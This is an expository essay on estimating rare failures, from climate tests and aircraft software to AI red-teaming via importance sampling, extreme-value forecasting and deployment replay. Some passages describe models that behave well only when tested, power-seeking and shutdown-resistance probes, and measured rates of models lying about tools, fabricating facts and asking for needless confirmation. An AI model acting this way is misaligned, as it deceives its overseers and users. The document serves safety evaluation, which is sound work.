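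A rough upper bound is much easier to get than an accurate measurement. For a ten-year test at 0.4 watts, about a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, the formula gives an error of 95%, which is too large to measure the response usefully. But natural variation has a fixed size in degrees, so a very large response would stand out from it. MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that such a test could give 90% confidence that the true response, scaled up to the equivalent of a carbon dioxide doubling, is at most 1.5°C above the measured one. If the test measured 1.5°C, anything above 3°C would be unlikely. This bound does not account for errors from slow feedbacks, but it could still be valuable to a government mainly worried about an extreme response.

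### Measuring reflected sunlight

Temperature is a slow and noisy indicator. Droplets cool the planet by raising its albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that it reflects, and satellites measure albedo directly. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) added artificial increases in albedo to satellite records from 2000 to 2012 to find out how large a change had to be to be detected. They defined the detection limit as the smallest increase that a standard statistical test picked up in at least 95% of attempts.

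With five years of data before the change and one year after it, the smallest detectable change in the whole planet's albedo was about 0.002 (for example, a rise from 0.293 to 0.295), equivalent to roughly 0.7 watts per square metre. By the formula above, detecting the same intervention from global temperature would take about eight years, even under a less demanding standard.

A test over a smaller area must change albedo much more to be detected. In a belt around the equator, the limit was 0.01 for a one-year test, about the size of Pinatubo's effect there, and 0.03 for a three-month test. In small patches of the subtropical Pacific, where researchers might try to brighten clouds, the limit was 0.04 to 0.05 for a year and about 0.2 for three months. An increase of 0.04 in one such patch would change the albedo of the whole planet by about a millionth.

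Starting a test gradually is safest, but it makes the effect harder to detect. Seidel and colleagues found that an abrupt global increase in albedo of 0.002 had a 60 to 100% chance of detection, depending on how long they waited, while a gradual rise to the same level had only a 30 to 80% chance. A shorter record from before the test lowered the chance further. Operators who want to start slowly therefore need good measurements from well before they start. Even a clear rise in albedo would confirm only that the planet reflects more light, so operators still wouldn't know who gets less rain.

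AI systems can have weak effects too. Suppose 10% of people make a serious financial mistake in a given year, and regular use of a chatbot raises this to 10.5%. Each conversation could look fine on its own. A study would need about 20,000 users and 20,000 comparable non-users to have an even chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. Halving the increase to a quarter of a point would quadruple the number needed to about 80,000 in each group, by the same square rule. Across the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, a half-point increase would mean six million more people making such a mistake that year.

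Developers can assign people to the two groups at random, so that both live through the same year and differ only in their access to the chatbot. Random assignment works less well when users affect non-users, or when the harm takes longer to appear than the study lasts.

### The rule of three

With rare failures, the difficulty is instead deciding what to conclude when a test finds none. If a chatbot does give out a working recipe for a poison, nobody needs statistics to distinguish that from background noise.

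Suppose each query has the same probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability that n queries in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

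$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

If a model answers 1,000 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, the test therefore can't rule out three million failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test provides no evidence for that.

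| Clean test prompts | Upper bound on failures per day at a billion queries |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate half as high takes twice as many trials, whereas detecting an effect half as large in the climate case takes four times as many. But a system used a billion times a day must have a very low failure rate, so the test must still be very large.

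Three billion prompts is three full days of use. If each prompt cost one cent to run and grade, the test would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford for a serious enough risk. Grading would be harder, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a million would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If the grader misses half of the real failures, the upper bound doubles. Three billion trials of an AI agent that takes a day over each task would add up to about eight million years of work.

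As with any clean result, the bound carries over to real use only if the test prompts are a fair sample of it.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before chatbots, when computers began to fly passenger aircraft. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and an aircraft has many of them.

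Two papers from 1993 examined whether testing could ever demonstrate such reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the expensive systems they had in mind.

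This is less of a problem for AI models, because copying one takes little beyond the computing power to run it. Butler and Finelli also point out that the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system received only one input a day in real use, and testers could run an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same reliability target would take about 1.3 years. They were not optimistic about this shortcut, for two reasons that also apply to AI agents: slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

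Another hope was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that faults causing frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time. An AI developer who patches each harmful response that testers find should expect something similar. Early patches may help a great deal,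 but the remaining failures will be the ones that testing is worst at finding.

Redundancy didn't solve the problem either, because separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the computer accepts the answer that at least two versions give. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. This is a reason to be careful when a developer multiplies the failure rate of an AI model by that of a second model that checks its output, particularly if both learned from similar data.

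Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a system has run for some period without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, a tester must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

### Driverless cars

Cars are a useful test of these arguments because their failures are rare, but not extremely rare. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night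 at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

In reality, driverless cars will sometimes kill people, so the test must cover many more miles. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars have 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, and 215 billion if they have only 5% fewer. The square rule applies again because the test must now detect a small difference between two rates, which chance variation in the number of deaths can hide.

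More common failures are far easier to test for. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. The 100 cars could drive that in two months.

In December 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones objected on a mailing list that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars was an arbitrary choice. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to be allowed into mass use. Jones's arithmetic is right, but Strigini's reply is fair, because 100,000 cars on public roads already amount to mass use and the evidence would therefore come from deployment.

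By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). This is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if all those miles passed without a death. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a company that drives mostly in a few cities.

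The evidence on less extreme outcomes is much stronger. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles and been in about three crashes that caused death or serious injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, but 4% more crashes of all kinds in Austin, where the sample was small.

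The same miles of driving can be enough to answer one question and far too few to answer another. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries, and that human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A driver no better than the average human would also have had none about 30% of the time. For injuries of any severity, Waymo's figures imply about five crashes where human drivers would have had about 35, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

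Using common failures as evidence about rare ones is fairly reasonable for cars, since whatever prevents most injury crashes probably prevents many fatal ones. It is riskier for AI models, whose worst failures may have quite different causes from their everyday ones. For example, rarely getting a date wrong does not make a model less likely to help someone make a weapon.

### What earlier knowledge can add

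Before a car goes on the road, its makers have run simulations, checked the brakes and compared the design with earlier ones. The calculations so far ignore this evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a cautious way to include it.

Their method needs only a limited statement of belief, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many complete sets of beliefs are compatible with that statement. The method uses the one that makes a clean record least reassuring, in which a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than a human, so that it is as hard as possible to catch. For n miles without a death, the likelihood ratio between the two is then

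$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^n \approx e^{\,n(p-\epsilon)}$$

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the goal, a hundredth of p. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

This is a large reduction in the miles needed, but most of the confidence was there before the test began. Strigini writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". Under the same assumptions, someone who started out 50% confident would need about 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Someone who started at 10% would need about 476 million, and someone already 95% confident would need none.

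Suppose a dangerous chatbot gives one catastrophic reply in a billion and a safe one never does. By the same formula, the likelihood ratio after 1,000 clean prompts is about 1.000001, so the test provides almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe, and a decision to release it would need some other justification.

The earlier confidence has to come from somewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest building it partly on simple safety mechanisms, such as a separate system that brings the car to a halt, which engineers can check by conventional methods because it need not use machine learning. A developer's past record is a weaker basis. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time as

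$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

A company that has released ten models without a disaster could claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will not cause one. Even that figure holds only if the eleventh resembles the others, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

One option is to design the system so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and the usual practice was to add separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, which is feasible. AI developers could similarly assume that the model will occasionally do the dangerous thing, and limit its access so that one failure isn't a catastrophe. This works for an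 agent that could delete a database, because the company can keep a backup, but not for a reply that is itself the harm, such as instructions for a weapon. For those replies, developers need a way to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by counting failures in tests.

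## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Counting failures uses only part of the information in a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful reply. A tester who asks it once will almost certainly record a pass, the same result as for a query that never gets a harmful reply. To tell the two queries apart, the tester needs to know the elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to a given query produces a specified unwanted output.

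One way to measure rare failures is to give a model the same request thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition also distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from Llama-3.1-8B. The two tied on single replies, but Qwen2.5-7B ended about ten percentage points lower.

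These figures depend on an automated judge, another model that decides whether each reply is harmful. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm, even if no reply was harmful. But false alarms at that rate would also have pushed Olmo's figure far above 17.9%. Unless the judge raised false alarms much more often on Llama's replies, most of Llama's 74% probably reflects replies that were harmful.

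Asking a model the same question repeatedly is too slow for estimating very small probabilities. Testers who can see the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular reply can multiply these probabilities, which is quicker and gives the exact chance of that reply, even if the model would write it only once in a billion attempts. But this covers only one wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

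### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures at untested scales using elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful response. Most queries have a negligible chance of doing so, so much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how likely the worst query in 1,000 is to cause harm. A larger deployment will contain riskier queries, and the method estimates how much riskier by extending the trend in the highest probabilities as the number of queries grows.

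Probabilities are an awkward scale for this, because a rising trend could pass 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.000001 gives a score of −2.63, 0.0001 gives −2.22, and 0.5 gives 0.37.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a random sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the logarithm of S then falls along a straight line once ψ is high enough:

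$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b$$

The left side equals −log n, and solving for Q gives the forecast:

$$Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

A developer finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The developer then puts the expected number of deployment queries into the formula to get a score, Q, and converts it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

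Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.000001 and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.0001. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. The score then rises by about 0.41 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
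|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.45 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that causes harm about once in 60 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the worst query in the test had a probability of causing harm of 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries would drop from 0.017 to about 0.006.

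Many unlikely failures can also add up without any single query standing out. The chance of at least one harmful reply across n queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues estimate this total by combining the probabilities they measured with values from the fitted line for the rarer, worse queries.

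### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a key fact. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely each query was to make a model respond with one fixed sentence containing that fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which have not been trained as assistants. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

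The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by a factor of about 3,000 on average, even if all the others were off by the full factor of ten. Some of these misses probably don't matter, since few decisions depend on whether a single query fails once in a billion attempts or once in a trillion.

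The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the straight-line method leans towards caution. That is safer, but a developer using it would still get a figure that was too low about one time in three.

In a smaller experiment more relevant to developers, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key word for the topic. They forecast how often the worst of up to 10,000 queries would produce a harmful reply, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would bring no query worse than the worst test query gave an error of about a factor of three. When a later query produced harmful replies more than 50% of the time but no test query had, the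 forecast also exceeded 50% in three out of four cases. These results are encouraging, although a key word is a crude sign that the reply's instructions would work.

The method also did fairly well on ordinary use. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a medical or sales assistant. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average and too low about 24% of the time. When no prompt in the test had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error rose to 0.14. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it has real tools.

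Forecasts can be useful for comparisons even when the absolute numbers are rough. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between spending a fixed red-teaming budget on many queries to a cheap model or fewer to an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

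None of these experiments came near the size of a real deployment. The forecasts of the worst query stopped at 90,000 queries, and a popular chatbot receives a billion a day. Reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, as Jones and colleagues argue, but the evidence that the line stays straight ends about four orders of magnitude short of a billion.

### Sampling from a model made more likely to fail

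The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities to start from, and asking every query 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a long-established technique for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it fails more often, sample replies from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. The estimated probability of harm is

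$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where k is the number of replies and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The chance that the original model would write reply x is p(x), and the chance that the altered model would write it is q(x).

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in 10, and that the alteration made every harmful reply 1,000 times more likely, so each has a weight p/q of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 would be harmful, and the formula gives 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's true rate. A tester who took 500 replies from the original model would see no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

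The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. How much it varies between runs depends on the alteration. A weak alteration produces few failures, while a strong one may produce mostly failures that the original would hardly ever write and few of the ones it is more likely to write. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original, let the original finish replies that the altered model began, and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

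The method generally gave results that agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but used 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user too readily, and for invented facts.

Estimates that need little compute made it practical to study how the wording of a request affects the chance of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each, Llama-3.1-8B produced harm for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the risk when other people ask for the same thing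 in different words.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, and the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. The method still combines well with that of Jones and colleagues, because importance sampling can estimate the probabilities and the straight line can extend them to a much larger number of queries.

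### Other ways to reach rare failures

Several groups published alternatives during 2026. Most of them also make failures more common and then correct for it, but they change different things.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare a model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training, then push them in the opposite direction to the training's change until failures are common. In their main example, a model writes code that checks a secret token. An insecure check takes slightly longer for some guesses than for others, which can leak the secret. In 2,000 attempts, the model usually made no such mistake either before or after training. By the rule of three, that puts both failure rates below about 0.15%, but it can't show whether the training helped.

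To estimate the original model's failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues measure failures in one amplified version. They then calculate how quickly the probability of those failing replies falls as the amplification decreases. If 10% of replies fail, and each step back towards the original cuts the rate tenfold, four steps give a rate of one in 100,000. An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri extrapolates similarly but needs graded replies from several amplified versions. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate by Reichherzer and colleagues was within a factor of three of a direct count.

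Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model to fail, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Nearly all were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short passage. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's token probabilities. Checking an estimate for a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion attempts.

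This is good evidence that importance sampling can work at such low probabilities, but weaker evidence that it can work for dangerous behaviour. Retraining needs a signal that steers the model towards the failure. When the failure is a single token, the signal is that token's probability, but someone would have to design a signal for an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, and found in preliminary experiments that errors grow as the signal matches the failure less closely.

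Another approach leaves the model unchanged and puts more of the sampling into rare kinds of reply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through its replies and sorts the unfinished replies into groups. The method then copies replies in the rare groups, drops some from the common groups, and adjusts the weights to compensate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies have begun to comply with a harmful request, it might turn those 10 into 500 copies, each with a fiftieth of the original weight.

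The gain from this method was modest. For a story prompt that led to toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts, it needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling when used with the best settings. Sorting replies only by how toxic they already looked took more samples than direct sampling, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its opening. Even with the best settings, the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself. Estimates from the altered-model methods in the same comparison varied even more.

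*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, which are often all that outside testers can see. The method looks for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies, raising the threshold in stages. At each stage, it searches near the prompts that have come closest to the extreme so far. Suppose 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 words, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 4,000. The chance of a reply over 4,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

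Eshra and colleagues applied this method to ten open models and also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong replies. The method suits reply length because length varies by degree. A flat refusal gives a tester little idea how close the model came to complying, so there may be no intermediate stages to measure. The prompts were artificially built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

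| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's internal activity | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | Token probabilities before and after safety training | About 1,000 graded replies where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Model weights and a training signal | Over 800 times less computation, on average, for token events rarer than one in 10 million |
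| Liu and colleagues | Which unfinished replies continue | Internal activity for the best results | About 2 times fewer samples at best |
| Eshra and colleagues | Which prompts to try | Prompts and replies | Estimates from as few as 200 evaluations |

Direct sampling needs more samples as failures become rarer, so a method tested on rarer events can show a larger gain over it. The gains in the table therefore do not rank the methods.

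### What the estimates assume

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues assumes that the line stays straight. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in a language in which the model's safety training barely works. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores would probably all come from ordinary queries, and the line would extend their trend without accounting for the other language. Extreme value theory can't rule this out, because it describes what happens in a large enough sample and doesn't guarantee that 1,000 queries are enough. Larger tests help. In the main experiment, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

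The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. A trial with early users or a replay of past conversations can supply realistic queries, but attackers change their methods once they see how a model responds. If someone posts a successful query online, thousands of people may send it, and a forecast that treats every query as an independent random draw will be far too low.

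Every method needs a judge to identify harm. When real failures are very rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. The judge can also miss subtle or well-hidden harm, and no amount of sampling will correct that.

The definition of harm can also change. Liu and colleagues collected samples under a strict definition of a toxic story, then reused them under a looser one that made toxic stories nearly seven times as common. Estimates from the altered-model methods were then about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. Estimates from Liu and colleagues' own method were off by 1% to 14%. A developer who used an altered model could avoid the problem, but would have to collect new samples.

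The assumption most likely to cause trouble seems to be that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. For example, a chatbot might normally refuse to explain a dangerous procedure but occasionally describe it inside a short story. An alteration that weakens its refusals might make it explain the procedure directly almost every time. The sample would then contain many failures, but nearly all would be direct explanations, which the original hardly ever gives, and the stories would be missing.

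Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases of this in programming tasks. In one task, the amplified model's failures included none of the insecure programs that the original model wrote in direct tests. Importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1.3% of its true value, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2% of the true value, so the interval did not reveal the underestimate. Extending the trend from the same batch of replies overestimated the rate by only 31%. On the same task, for a version of the model from earlier in its safety training, the trend estimate was about five times too high, while importance sampling was about a third too high.

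It therefore makes sense to calculate both estimates, and a large gap between them is a reason to doubt them. Agreement is less informative because both rely on the same failures. Yang and colleagues similarly note that the weights in importance sampling can look stable even when the sample has missed an entire type of failure. In the programming tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues could identify the missing failures only because they had also done the compute-intensive direct count.

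### Errors that are too low and errors that are too high

An estimate that is ten times too low could lead a company to release a dangerous model, while one that is ten times too high might delay a release unnecessarily. Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the best method can depend on which error is worse. They estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Their own method, which approaches the rare event in stages, generally did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted more.

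One existing measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, already treats the two directions differently. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, nearly five times the loss of about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss. Zeros are common because some methods search for a prompt that triggers the failure and never find one. Parulekar and Liu modify the loss so that a zero receives a large but finite penalty, and so that users can choose how much more to penalise underestimates. A zero from such a search shows only that the search found no triggering prompt, which is much weaker than evidence that the failure can't happen.

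### Models that choose when to fail

All of these methods rely on a failure being as likely in testing as in real use. A model that behaves strategically could break this assumption. Suppose a model would help build a weapon only if it was confident that the request came from a real user. Every test query would then have an elicitation probability close to zero, and the ten highest scores would show no useful trend.

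Altering the model might make it fail during the test, which would show investigators what it can do. But importance sampling would weight each failure by the tiny chance that the original model would have written it in the test. The estimate could therefore be accurate for the test but far too low for deployment, and taking more samples would not correct it.

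## Replaying real use before release

Estimates of rare failures are reliable only if the test queries resemble what people send, and the queries testers invent often look quite different. A company that already runs a popular chatbot can instead replay past conversations to see how its next model would have replied. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

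### How a replay works

The researchers randomly sample messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply. For example, a user might have asked for a week of dinner recipes, then for cheaper ones, and then complained that the cheaper ones contained nuts. If the second message is the sampled one, the new model receives the first request, the old model's recipes and the request for cheaper ones, and replies to that last request.

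An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add anything important and finalise the instructions a grading model will use to flag replies in each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. The forecast can be proved wrong by real use, which is a considerable advantage over a score on deliberately difficult prompts that nobody expects to match real use.

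Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before replying. The grader looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

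The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Before a release, a developer mostly wants to know which problems will get better or worse. OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test uses real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. In those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of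 changes that large.

The comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still did better, partly because a test that every model passes can't show which one will do worse in use.

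Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast gets a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others in every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that leaves every rate unchanged from GPT-5.2.

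Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate, and scored both sets of forecasts with

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower is better, and a forecast equal to the true rate does best on average. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

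| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
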